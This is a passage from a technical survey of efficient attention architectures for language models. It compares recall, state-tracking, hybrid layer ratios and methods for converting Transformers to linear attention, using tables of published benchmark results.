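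The recall gains were larger but uneven. On the needle test with several keys, log-linear GDN scored 49.4% at 4,000 tokens, up from 23.0%, while the Transformer scored 62.6%. At 16,000 tokens, log-linear GDN scored 10.2%, up from 5.2%, while the Transformer scored 75.2%. The improvement on MQAR was small, and the researchers acknowledge that a significant gap to Transformers remains. They trained each language model only once, and the needle tests are again a proxy for recall from ordinary documents.

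*Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects by content instead. It cuts the text into segments, starts a new state for each and saves the final state of every finished segment. Adding up the saved states would give plain linear attention again, so the model weights each one by the similarity between the current token and the average of the segment's tokens, or reads only the few most similar segments. The method is an ordinary recurrent model when there is one segment and comes close to full attention when there is one segment per token.

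A long text therefore needs more segments or longer ones. If the segment length is fixed, the memory grows in proportion to the text, like a KV cache but more slowly. A head with a 128 × 128 state stores as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens, so segments must be much longer than that to save much memory. Behrouz and colleagues report that caching improves several recurrent models on recall tasks, but that Transformers remain the most accurate.

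### Training a small model while reading

Test-time training applies the delta rule's gradient step to a small neural network instead of a matrix. The network's weights are the state, and each new token trains them a little further. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) calls this training the inner loop and the ordinary training of the full model the outer loop. Researchers hope that a network can compress a long text better than a matrix, much as pretraining compresses a huge collection of text into a model's weights.

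The basic version trains the small network g, with weights W, to reduce the error

‖g(k_t; W) − v_t‖²

If g is a matrix, this gives DeltaNet. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) replaces this error with the model's own prediction loss. If a text mentions "Mary Bell" and later "Mary" again, training on the first mention makes the model give "Bell" a higher probability after the second "Mary", although no layer attends to the earlier text.

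The model is a Transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, updating some of the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its blocks. The outer loop trains the starting weights to minimise the model's loss after these updates, which requires gradients of gradients.

In matched runs with 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, this model's loss improved with longer context as much as full attention's did, up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 and GDN fell behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. In smaller runs with 760 million parameters, the loss was 2.827 with the attention window alone, 2.818 with the earlier key-value version of test-time training and 2.805 with the new version.

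This is the strongest result for test-time training, but it is measured in loss, which barely reflects recall. Tandon and colleagues do not aim for exact recall either. They compare their model to a person who remembers what a lecture taught but not the lecturer's first word. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the training target again, so the small network learns to predict the hidden vector at the next position.

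The best-known relative of these methods is Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024. It adds momentum and a forgetting gate to the updates and combines the memory with attention over short chunks of text. *Decision Titan* (2026) reports that these changes improved on test-time training in needle-in-a-haystack tests, the easier proxy.

Independent evidence on Titans is limited. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to rebuild it without official code for *Titans Revisited*. Their version predicted masked words in news articles with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary Transformer, and with 5.2% accuracy when the memory was removed. When they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text, accuracy hardly changed. These models are too weak to show how well the design works at scale.

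*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested recall directly in a tiny Titans model that had stored 10 to 50 facts. The model fitted all of them during training but completed between 0% and 40% correctly when tested. These numbers are weak evidence because Titans was only a baseline for a rival method, but they resemble the pattern in linear models, where storing a fact is easier than retrieving it.

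### Tracking a changing state

Besides recall, a model needs memory for state tracking. Some problems require it to apply a long series of changes in order and know the result, as in the shell game that Complex KDA learned to follow. Some linear-time models track state better than Transformers.

The simplest example is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A model can solve it by storing a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign whenever the model reads a one. Ordinary decay factors lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the number but cannot change its sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proposed extending the range down to −1, which makes the sign change possible. The eigenvalues in the title are these decay factors.

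DeltaNet needs only a small change to do this. Before it adds new content, its update multiplies the state by I − β k kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. With β = 1, this erases whatever the state holds in the direction k. With β = 2, it flips the sign in that direction, which is called a Householder reflection. If k = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps two entries, so a single token can turn a state of (3, 5) into (5, 3).

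Moving three items round in a circle takes two swaps. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies several reflections per token, each with its own key, value and strength. Two reflections together make a rotation. In theory, n reflections per token allow one layer to track any rearrangement of n + 1 items. Training sequences had up to 128 rearrangements, and test sequences had up to 512. One layer with two reflections per token handled three items reliably beyond the training length, and five items needed four reflections. Four items needed only two, because the model learned to represent their rearrangements as rotations in three-dimensional space. DeltaNet could not learn the four-item task even with five layers. With strengths limited to the usual range, DeltaProduct failed even at the training length.

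Siems and colleagues also compared DeltaProduct with a Transformer on parity and on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The models were trained on expressions of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on expressions of up to 256. DeltaProduct did best on the hardest task, modular arithmetic with brackets. In theory, Transformers should struggle with such problems because a fixed number of attention layers has to combine a long chain of steps, whereas a recurrent model can apply one step per token. But Mamba and GLA, with their usual decay factors, cannot add numbers modulo 3 over sequences of arbitrary length, so only linear-time models with certain update rules have this advantage.

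The skill these tests measure is different from recall and has so far done little to improve recall from documents. Siems and colleagues trained six language models with and without the extra reflections, and none scored above 7% on FDA. The extra reflections did lower perplexity somewhat and kept it steadier on texts far longer than the 2,048 tokens used in training, possibly because the model can clear its memory faster. The computation needed for the recurrence grows in proportion to the number of reflections.

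## How much full attention must a hybrid keep?

Keeping some full-attention layers has been the most reliable way so far to restore recall. In the runs by Siems and colleagues, using full attention in every fourth layer helped far more than a new update rule. The largest open models with linear layers, such as Kimi K3, are hybrids for this reason. But each full-attention layer adds back some of the computation and KV cache memory that linear layers save, so developers want to keep as few as the model needs.

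### Interleaved, parallel and head-wise hybrids

In an interleaved hybrid, each layer uses a single mechanism. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines one with 752 million parameters and 24 layers, of which 18 use GDN and six use full attention. Kimi K3 has nearly the same ratio at 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, which is software for running language models.

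In a parallel hybrid, every block feeds the same input to an attention path and a recurrent path, then merges their outputs. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) tests merging them with a simple average, a learned projection and a further attention step. One Falcon model with 521 million parameters has 36 such blocks, with Mamba-2 as the recurrent path. Since every block contains attention, this layout saves memory only if the attention paths are narrower than a Transformer's.

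Head-wise hybrids use different mechanisms in different heads of the same layer. Hymba, for example, uses softmax attention in some heads and state-space updates in the rest. This halved the cache without hurting accuracy, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. Other designs reduce the resources that attention uses. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Zamba, which reuses one attention module at several depths of a Mamba model, and YOCO, whose upper layers share a single KV cache.

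Zhang and colleagues chose interleaving for Kimi Linear because it kept the software simpler and the training more stable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controlled comparison of interleaved and head-wise versions of a small model that combines full attention with attention to the last 128 tokens. The two reached similar quality on short and long text, but the head-wise version took longer to learn to use long contexts.

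### The quadratic cost remains

A 3:1 hybrid still compares every pair of tokens in a quarter of its layers. For a text of n tokens, with vectors of d numbers and H heads, Wang and colleagues calculate that softmax attention takes about 2dn operations per token, while GDN takes 8d²/H at any length. The two are equal when n is four times the head size (d/H), or 512 tokens for heads of size 128. At 128,000 tokens, an attention layer with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B does 250 times as much arithmetic as a GDN layer with the same dimensions.

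Replacing 24 of that model's 32 attention layers with GDN would therefore cut the total computation in all 32 layers to 25.3% of the original at 128,000 tokens. Doubling the text length would still multiply that computation by 3.98, almost as much as in a Transformer. The table shows the savings at each ratio for a model of this shape.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Quadratic term and cache, relative to full attention | Text length for the same quadratic work | Cache at a million tokens |
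|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 131 GB |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.4× | 66 GB |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2× | 33 GB |
| 7 | 1/8 | 2.8× | 16 GB |
| 15 | 1/16 | 4× | 8 GB |

A 3:1 hybrid can process a text four times as long as a full-attention model can with the same cache, but only twice as long with the same quadratic work. A hybrid is a linear-time model only if all its attention layers have a fixed window. Sebastian Raschka's *hybrid attention* points out that the ratio is more informative than the label "hybrid".

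Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Attention Search Linear*, choose between softmax attention and GDN for each block of tokens instead of each layer. A small scoring layer averages the vectors in a block and assigns the block either to softmax attention, which caches its keys and values, or to GDN, which uses it to update the state. For later tokens, the model reads from both the cache and the state and adds the results. If m of the n tokens go to softmax attention, the computation grows with m × n. Caching one token in ten would therefore cut the quadratic term to a tenth, but the growth would become linear only if the number of cached tokens stopped increasing with the length of the text.

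### Recall rises with attention, but language scores barely move

Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of linear to full-attention layers. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The linear layers were RetNet, GLA, DeltaNet, GDN, HGRN or HGRN2. HGRN stores a single vector, while the others store a matrix. HGRN2 uses one learned gate to set both how fast each channel fades and how much new content it receives.

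The table shows averages from their runs. The language score covers six tests of common sense, science questions and word prediction, for all six designs at both sizes. The recall scores cover RULER tasks and leave out RetNet and HGRN, which recalled almost nothing at any ratio, and the 340-million-parameter models, which were too small to recall much.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Language score | Recall, average | DeltaNet | GDN | GLA | HGRN2 |
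|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 47.2 | 25.6 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| 24 | 47.6 | 33.8 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 12 | 47.8 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 47.9 | 39.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 39.5 |

Language scores vary by less than a point, while recall rises by 14 points from the pure linear models to the 3:1 hybrids. More than half of that gain comes from switching one layer in 25 to full attention (24:1). The Transformer scored 42.3 on recall. Wang and colleagues' own averages show recall rising by about 17% between 24:1 and 3:1, although they write that it nearly doubles.

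Recall does not rise steadily with the share of attention within each design. DeltaNet scored 41.7 at 24:1 and only 35.2 at 12:1, and doubling the share of attention should not lower recall by 6.5 points. Training runs probably differ by about that much by chance, so the study is much stronger evidence for keeping some attention than for choosing 3:1 over 6:1. The study recommends a ratio from 3:1 to 6:1.

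The linear model that was best on its own was not always the best in a hybrid. As a pure model, HGRN2 had much weaker recall than DeltaNet or GDN, but at 6:1 it had the highest score of the four. On the language tests at 340 million parameters, GDN was the best pure model, yet a 6:1 HGRN2 hybrid beat it by 1.4 points. By Allen-Zhu's measurements, a 1.4-point difference could be noise. The reversal in recall is larger, so developers cannot safely choose a hybrid's linear layers by testing them alone.

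Some hybrids had higher average recall than the Transformer, but their gains came mostly on the easier tests. On RULER's single-needle tasks, the 3:1 GDN hybrid scored 87.5% and the Transformer 55.9%, but on questions about documents, the hybrid scored 30.0% and the Transformer 41.2%. The training passages were only 4,096 tokens long, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-offs hold in models above 10 billion parameters or on texts of 128,000 tokens.

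### Kimi Linear's ratio test

Zhang and colleagues tested several ratios of linear to full attention in a 16-layer model before choosing 3:1 for Kimi Linear. They gave every version the same amount of compute and measured perplexity on the training text and on a separate, higher-quality collection.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Full-attention layers out of 16 | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
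|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 8 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 2 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 1 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Full attention alone did worse than every hybrid except the one with a single attention layer. The hybrids with 3:1 and 1:1 ratios of linear-time to full attention layers were practically equal, so Zhang and colleagues preferred 3:1, which has half the cache. Quality dropped more clearly at 7:1, where validation perplexity rose even though training perplexity did not. The best and worst results differ by about 3%.

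This experiment measured perplexity, which barely reflects recall. It shows that four attention layers out of 16 are enough for ordinary prediction in a small model, but evidence about retrieval has to come from studies like Wang's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, nevertheless treats the experiment as the definitive one and describes 3:1 as roughly the point where retrieval becomes adequate. The guide also notes that the developers of Kimi, OLMo Hybrid and Qwen arrived at 3:1 separately, which is some evidence that the ratio is a sensible compromise but does not establish that recall would suffer at 6:1.

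### Can linear layers replace missing attention layers?

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding linear layers does not help on some problems. Its task is a chain of table lookups in which each answer becomes part of the next question. A version with two lookups might give the model a table of mayors by city and year, then a table of who lives where, then the name Ann, and finally the year 1994. The model must name the mayor of Ann's city in 1994 without writing down the city first. The tables appear in the reverse of the order the model needs them, so it cannot combine them as it reads.

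Three full-attention layers can solve this example. At the token "Ann", the first layer retrieves her city. At the token "1994", the second layer fetches the city from the previous token, and the third finds the mayor for that city and year. In general, L + 1 layers are enough for L lookups. Chen, Peng and Wu had shown earlier that L layers are not enough unless their size grows with a power of the text's length.

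Ye and colleagues prove that a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers cannot solve L lookups on long enough texts, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each full-attention layer. For two lookups, this means that one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers is not enough. The result covers any linear layer that updates a fixed-size state token by token, including Mamba, RWKV and GDN.

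The proof models the computation as a game with one player for each table. A full-attention layer lets a player with later text send everything it knows to the players with earlier text, and each of them replies with a message tailored to that information. In a linear layer, each player can only pass a fixed-size message to the next, and must write it without knowing what comes later. The last table needed has so many possible versions that many of them must produce exactly the same messages. Some of those versions require different answers, so the model must get at least one wrong.

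The conference's lay summary of *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* goes further and states that linear layers cannot make up for even one missing attention layer. A stronger version of the theorem covers hybrids with L full-attention layers, but only if no linear layer stands between the first two. With a linear layer there, two full-attention layers are enough for the mayor example, because the linear layer can carry Ann's city forward to the next token. Linear layers can therefore replace full attention for moving a small fact a short distance, but not for looking it up in a long table.

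The theorem is also very far from the size of real models. It applies when

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

where H is the number of heads, d their size, p the bits per number and n the length of the text. For two lookups the exponent is 1/1024. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536, and the text would need about 10^4932 tokens. Trained models run into trouble much earlier for other reasons. Allen-Zhu's 8B Transformers have more than enough layers for two lookups, but they answered only about half of the two-step questions.

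Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and leave its practical importance to experiments. They list head-wise hybrids as an open case because the proof assumes that each layer uses a single mechanism. The limit disappears if a model can write out its intermediate answers. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a small one-layer Transformer can solve the whole chain this way.

### Which layers retrieve

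Qiao and colleagues studied what the different layers of a trained hybrid contribute. They trained a Transformer and six hybrids in which every second layer used full attention. In three of the hybrids, the other layers used sliding-window attention over the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, which also takes a fixed amount of computation per token. In the other three, those layers were recurrent and used GDN, Mamba-2 or Lightning Attention. Lightning Attention's memory fades at a fixed rate, like RetNet's. They trained all the models on 16,000-token passages, and most of the models had between 71 and 217 million parameters.

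Ordinary prediction loss was nearly the same for every design, but long-context quality differed, at least early in training. Qiao and colleagues measured long-context quality with LongPPL, a form of perplexity that focuses on tokens that depend on distant text. After little training, the hybrid with the 2,048-token window lagged well behind the others, but with more training all the hybrids approached the Transformer's level.

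To find out which layers carry the long-range information, the researchers limited one kind of layer at a time in the trained models to roughly the last 2,000 tokens. LongPPL got much worse in every hybrid when they limited the full-attention layers, but hardly changed when they limited the other layers, even for GDN, whose state can in principle hold content from any distance. They also hid a needle in a long text and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the last token's vector after each layer. The classifier's accuracy rose almost entirely at the full-attention layers in the middle of the model.

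The full-attention layers therefore do most of the long-range retrieval in these hybrids. This does not show that recurrent layers cannot retrieve, because when every second layer uses full attention, training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn a skill that the attention layers learn more easily.

Qiao and colleagues' results also partly conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that RetNet hybrids recalled almost nothing, since Lightning Attention uses the same update rule as RetNet. Qiao and colleagues' models had at least twice the share of attention layers and trained on passages four times as long, and either could explain the conflict. The type of linear layer may matter more when a hybrid has few full-attention layers.

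Another test supports the idea that the number of attention layers matters more than their share of the model's layers. Qiao and colleagues compared a 1:1 hybrid with a 3:1 hybrid, both with 128-token windows. The 3:1 version did worse on long text in the smallest models, which had only 10 to 12 layers, but the gap closed as the models grew. However, their largest model had 665 million parameters, and no run used more than about 100 billion tokens.

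Allen-Zhu reaches a similar division of labour by testing pure models instead of hybrids, and predicts that linear layers will not replace more than a sliding window of a few thousand tokens, even with much longer training. The paper outlines an experiment with hybrids that could test this prediction.

If the full-attention layers do the retrieving, improving them may help more than refining the linear ones. Transformers usually adjust attention scores according to the distance between tokens. Qiao and colleagues removed this adjustment from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with the 128-token window and relied on the other layers to track word order. At 665 million parameters, the hybrid's RULER average on texts of up to 16,000 tokens rose from 46.1% to 52.9%, while the Transformer scored 47.2%. Short-text scores did not change. Zhang and colleagues also left position information out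 of Kimi Linear's attention layers. A version that kept it was about as good on short tasks and worse on long ones.

### Why a longer window can hurt

A hybrid with a wider window learns to use long texts more slowly. Qiao and colleagues call this effect Large-Window Laziness and trace it to the training signal. They used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how strongly each prediction depends on tokens at different distances. The influence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back, and flat beyond that. A 2,048-token window therefore covers most of what helps to predict the next token, so training does little to teach the full-attention layers to use tokens further back.

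In the hybrid with the largest window, the heads that ended up retrieving the needle still spread their attention widely at a stage of training when the corresponding heads in the other models had become focused.

Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, found the same effect in models with no full attention. Their hybrids alternated sliding-window layers with xLSTM, a gated linear-time design. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter versions on 150 billion tokens, in passages of 16,000 tokens. Averaged over RULER's needle tasks and all text lengths, accuracy was about 34% with a 128-token window and about 18% with a 2,048-token window. When a single needle was hidden in 131,000 tokens, the short-window models found it about 30% of the time and the long-window model almost never did.

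Recurrent layers can thus learn some long-range recall when no other layer can do it. The hybrids also beat a pure xLSTM at recall, although they had half as many recurrent layers. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to the window layers, which handle nearby text so precisely that the recurrent layers can specialise in distant text.

Short windows lower scores on ordinary tasks. The 128-token model averaged 39.8% on 12 short-context benchmarks, and the 2,048-token model 40.9%. Cabannes and colleagues therefore chose a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens at random for each training batch, then used only the long window for the last tenth of training. This model averaged 40.8%, had lower perplexity than either fixed-window model, and found needles about as well as the short-window model. The method also worked at 7 billion parameters. In hybrids that alternate sliding windows with full attention,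 longer windows again reduced needle accuracy, consistent with Qiao and colleagues' results.

The advantage of short windows is much less clear outside needle tests. Cabannes and colleagues repeated the experiment with GDN in place of xLSTM. On a test with several needles, the short window scored 40.6% and the long one 28.8%. But the long window scored higher on LongBench (11.4 to 9.1) and BABILong (9.0 to 3.7), with random windows in between on both. These scores are all too low to show which window is best for real documents.

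## Can a trained Transformer be converted without losing quality?

Most of the comparisons so far are between separately trained models, so differences in data, learning rate and luck obscure the effect of the architecture. Conversion avoids much of this problem. Researchers replace the softmax attention in some or all layers of a trained Transformer, then briefly train the result to behave like the original. The model keeps everything else it learned in pretraining, so any loss of quality comes from the new layers or from how well the brief training fitted them. The losses have been small on short benchmarks but large on recall unless the model keeps some of its full-attention layers.

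### Swap the layers, match the outputs

The new layers start with the Transformer's query, key and value matrices. The parts that softmax attention lacks, such as the gates that set the decay factors, usually start from random values. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the procedure, which comes from an earlier recipe called RADLADS.

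In the first stage, the original and the converted model process the same text. Training reduces the squared distance between the vectors that each produces after every attention layer:

(1/T) Σ_t ‖u_t − u′_t‖²

Here u_t is the original's vector at token t, u′_t is the converted model's, and T is the number of tokens. This stage changes only the new layers and uses 100 million tokens. The second stage compares the two models' final predictions through the KL divergence,

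Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability that the original gives to token i and q_i is the converted model's. The result is zero when the two agree completely. If the original gives two candidates 0.8 and 0.2 and the converted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.09. All the weights can change in this stage, which uses 600 million tokens. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning then completes the recipe.

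Conversion is much cheaper than pretraining. *RADLADS* reports that 350 to 700 million tokens are enough, less than 0.005% of the original model's training text. It also reports that converting a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a variant of RWKV cost under $2,000. By comparison, one of Allen-Zhu's 8B runs cost about $100,000.

The short training also makes conversion results harder to interpret as evidence about the quality gap. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) shows that the perplexity of a freshly converted model depends heavily on the starting values of its new recurrent parameters, even when every version reuses the same matrices from the original. In a conversion of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, better starting values gave a lower loss from the first step and kept it lower during training. The untouched parts of the model also learned to work with softmax attention, which puts any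 replacement at a disadvantage. Some of the quality lost in a conversion therefore comes from the conversion process and would not be lost in a linear model trained from scratch.

### What a linear layer has to imitate

The conversion method LoLCATs brought the training down from billions of tokens to 40 million. It first trains the new layers, including their feature map, so that their outputs match those of the softmax layers, then fine-tunes the model through small low-rank corrections to its existing matrices. The feature map came from an earlier method, Hedgehog:

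φ(x) = (exp(f(x)), exp(−f(x)))

where f is a learned projection to half the length. According to *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025), earlier feature maps had trouble matching two properties of softmax: its sharp peaks, and weights that always rise with the dot product. The exponentials in Hedgehog's map supply both more closely.

LoLCATs also keeps softmax attention over a small window of recent tokens, but it still lost about 11 points on five-shot MMLU, falling from 65.4% to 54.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.9% to 67.7% on the 70B version. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues report near-lossless conversion in *Lizard*, with MMLU scores 9.4 to 24.5 points above earlier methods. Three of those methods had lost between 13 and 41 points on Llama 3 8B, which left much room for improvement.

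The choice of update rule also matters. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models* (2025) compares seven replacement mechanisms using the same recipe. Differences between them appeared early and persisted to 10 billion training tokens. Only designs that combine gating with the delta rule could still retrieve information from long texts.

Kuzina, Whatmough and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2026) offer an explanation in *The Key to Going Linear*. They froze the rest of the model so that only the design of the state update could affect the result. In their analysis, softmax attention relies on a series of projections, each of which removes a matrix's component along one key's direction and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, reading the state (6, 4) with the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 6.8. The projection changes the state to (1.92, −1.44), which returns 0 for that key and still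 returns 2.4 for the perpendicular key (0.8, −0.6). The delta rule at full strength performs this projection before it writes. GLA's decay can only shrink the 6 and the 4 separately, so it would have to erase both to make the first key return 0.

Kuzina and colleagues then added short convolutions, sink tokens, and a small, fixed-size cache for selected tokens to the linear layers. The sink tokens compensate for the learned tendency of Transformers to put unneeded attention weight on the first few tokens of the text. This happens because softmax weights must add up to one, even when a head has nothing useful to retrieve.

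With these additions, Kuzina and colleagues converted Llama and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. They report better MMLU scores than earlier conversion methods, and long-context retrieval as good as that of more complicated adaptive-cache methods. The converted models still lose some quality. One scores 63.2% on MMLU and comes within 0.3 points of the original Llama 3.1 8B on five other benchmarks. If that is the model they converted, it is still about two points worse on MMLU. Retrieval is the larger weakness, with a score of only 25.4% on RULER's needle tests with several keys at 4,000 tokens.

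### A short window with no retraining

A converted model is only worth having if it beats simpler ways of limiting memory. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, tested the simplest one. They kept the original Transformer and its weights, but let each token attend only to the first four tokens (the sink tokens) and the 60 most recent. This caps the cache at 64 entries per layer and requires no further training. Earlier papers on conversion had mostly compared their models with a sliding window that did not keep the sink tokens, which fails badly as soon as those tokens drop out of the window.

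The researchers compared the window with published conversions of 11 models, from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU and five tests of common sense and school science. They report that the window had the best average for nine models. Two of those results are weak evidence. The window's scores for QwQ-32B are identical to the original's on every test, which suggests an error, and the linear version of Llama 2 has no average to compare. Of the other nine comparisons, the window won seven, five of them by half a point or less.

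Even a tie counts against conversion, since the window needs no training. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, the window scored 60.6%, compared with 54.9% for LoLCATs and 60.0% for Llamba, which needed 12 billion tokens of training. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues summarise such results as "recovery", the converted model's score divided by the original's. This measure can overstate how much quality is retained, because a model that guessed at random on MMLU would still recover 38% of Llama 3.1 8B's score.

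These benchmarks also require little memory, since a 64-token window is enough to score well on them. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate the original and found that a window of just 16 tokens still gave strong common-sense scores, though the model's RULER score depended heavily on the window's size. A conversion method that combines linear attention with a window can therefore do well on benchmarks that require little memory even if its linear part contributes almost nothing.

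The methods differ more on harder tests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GSM8K contains school maths problems with written solutions, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The linear column shows the result of the best RWKV conversion on each test.

| Test | Original | Window of 64 | Window of 512 | Best linear conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 74.2 | 70.3 | not tested | 68.2 |
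| GSM8K | 75.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 12.8 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
| LongBench | 36.5 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| RULER, up to 16,000 tokens | 98.6 | 4.0 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| BABILong, 8,000 tokens | 62.2 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 |

The 64-token window fails completely on GSM8K, probably because the problem falls outside the window before the model finishes solving it. A 512-token window had the best average on both the generation and long-context tests for every model compared. But the linear model is ahead on HumanEval and BABILong in the table, and a 32-billion-parameter RWKV conversion scored 27.3 on LongBench against 17.4 for the window.

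The larger window also loses its memory advantage over linear attention. On a small test network, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that a window of 64 used less memory than linear attention and a window of 512 used more, though both were faster.

Neither approach recalls much over longer distances. With a single needle in 4,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B with full attention scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.8% on a third. The 512-token window scored 19% to 23%, and LoLCATs with the same window size scored 6% to 17%. If the needle can appear anywhere, it falls inside a 512-token window about 13% of the time, so most of the window's successes don't depend on long-range memory. The LoLCATs figures come from another paper, *STILL* (2026), whose method selects which tokens receive softmax attention instead of always using the most recent ones.

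### Would training from scratch do better?

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues acknowledge that linear models may need training from scratch, or much longer conversion, to benefit from their design. They converted the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GDN, GLA and a version of RWKV with about 100 million tokens of instruction data, and all three fell to between 24.6% and 27.5% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The RWKV conversions of Qwen2.5-7B, which used 600 million tokens, scored 66% to 68%. Scores this sensitive to the conversion recipe are weak evidence of what a linear layer can do. The comparison also leaves out hybrids, and the window might improve with some training of its own.

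Allen-Zhu's runs help separate the two kinds of loss. The 8B linear models at least matched a plain Llama on MMLU, so the few points that conversions lose there probably come from the conversion itself. The recall deficit appears both in linear models trained from scratch and in converted ones, even when the original Transformer recalls almost perfectly.

### Choosing the layers to leave alone

A converted model can keep some of its original attention layers, making it a hybrid like those trained from scratch. Li and colleagues converted 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with every possible number of full-attention layers. With just one such layer, common-sense scores came close to the original's, while RULER scores rose steadily as the number of such layers increased.

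For a fixed number of full-attention layers, the choice of which layers to keep made a large difference. The researchers first converted every layer to GDN. They then restored one original attention layer at a time, retrained each version briefly, and measured how close its predictions came to the original model's. The final hybrid keeps the attention layers that helped most when restored. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing layers when a quarter of the layers keep full attention. Every hybrid went through the same conversion.

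| How the layers were chosen | RULER, Llama 3.2 3B | RULER, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 46.1 | 69.0 |
| Rise in perplexity when a layer is removed | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| Drop on a synthetic lookup task when a layer is skipped | 59.0 | 63.9 |
| Gain in matching the original when a layer is restored | 75.4 | 86.3 |

Hybrids trained from scratch usually space their full-attention layers evenly, and they can learn to retrieve wherever those layers are. A trained Transformer already has its retrieval heads in particular layers, and conversion destroys any in the layers it replaces.

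Restoring one attention layer to an all-linear model was also more informative than removing one from the full Transformer. When Li and colleagues reversed their procedure and ranked layers by how little converting each one hurt the original model, the Llama hybrid scored only 49.5, though the Qwen hybrid still reached 82.6. The spare retrieval heads that Bick and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B could explain the difference, because removing one layer can look harmless when another compensates for it, even if the model needs at least one such layer.

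Removing layers may still be a good enough way to find a few that a model hardly uses. A Hugging Face model card, *Inkling-975B, 6 layers linearized to Gated DeltaNet (fused checkpoint)*, describes converting the six layers whose removal had the least effect on a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines. All six were near the end of the network, and replacing them with Gated DeltaNet raised perplexity by 1.9%. However, only one of the six had used full attention, and the card reports no recall scores.

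The choice of layers also depends on what replaces the others. When Li and colleagues repeated the selection with GLA, the two selections had only about six of the nine Qwen layers in common. The GLA hybrid scored 69.2 on RULER with the layers chosen for GLA, but 84.1 with those chosen for GDN. Scoring layers separately evidently misses how they work together.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, therefore choose all the layers at once. Their method, FlashMorph, gives every layer both its original attention and a trained linear replacement, and mixes the two outputs:

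h = α h_full + (1 − α) h_linear

Each layer has one gate α between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the gates, using long texts with hidden passkeys. It tries to keep the model's internal vectors at the answer close to the original's while keeping the sum of the gates small. The layers with the largest gates keep full attention.

The table shows average accuracy on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE for two small Qwen3 models, with GDN in three quarters of the layers.

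| Layer choice | Tokens used to choose | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | none | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Even spacing | none | 52.7 | 62.1 |
| Restoring one layer at a time | 20 billion | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| FlashMorph | 20 million | 62.1 | 70.2 |

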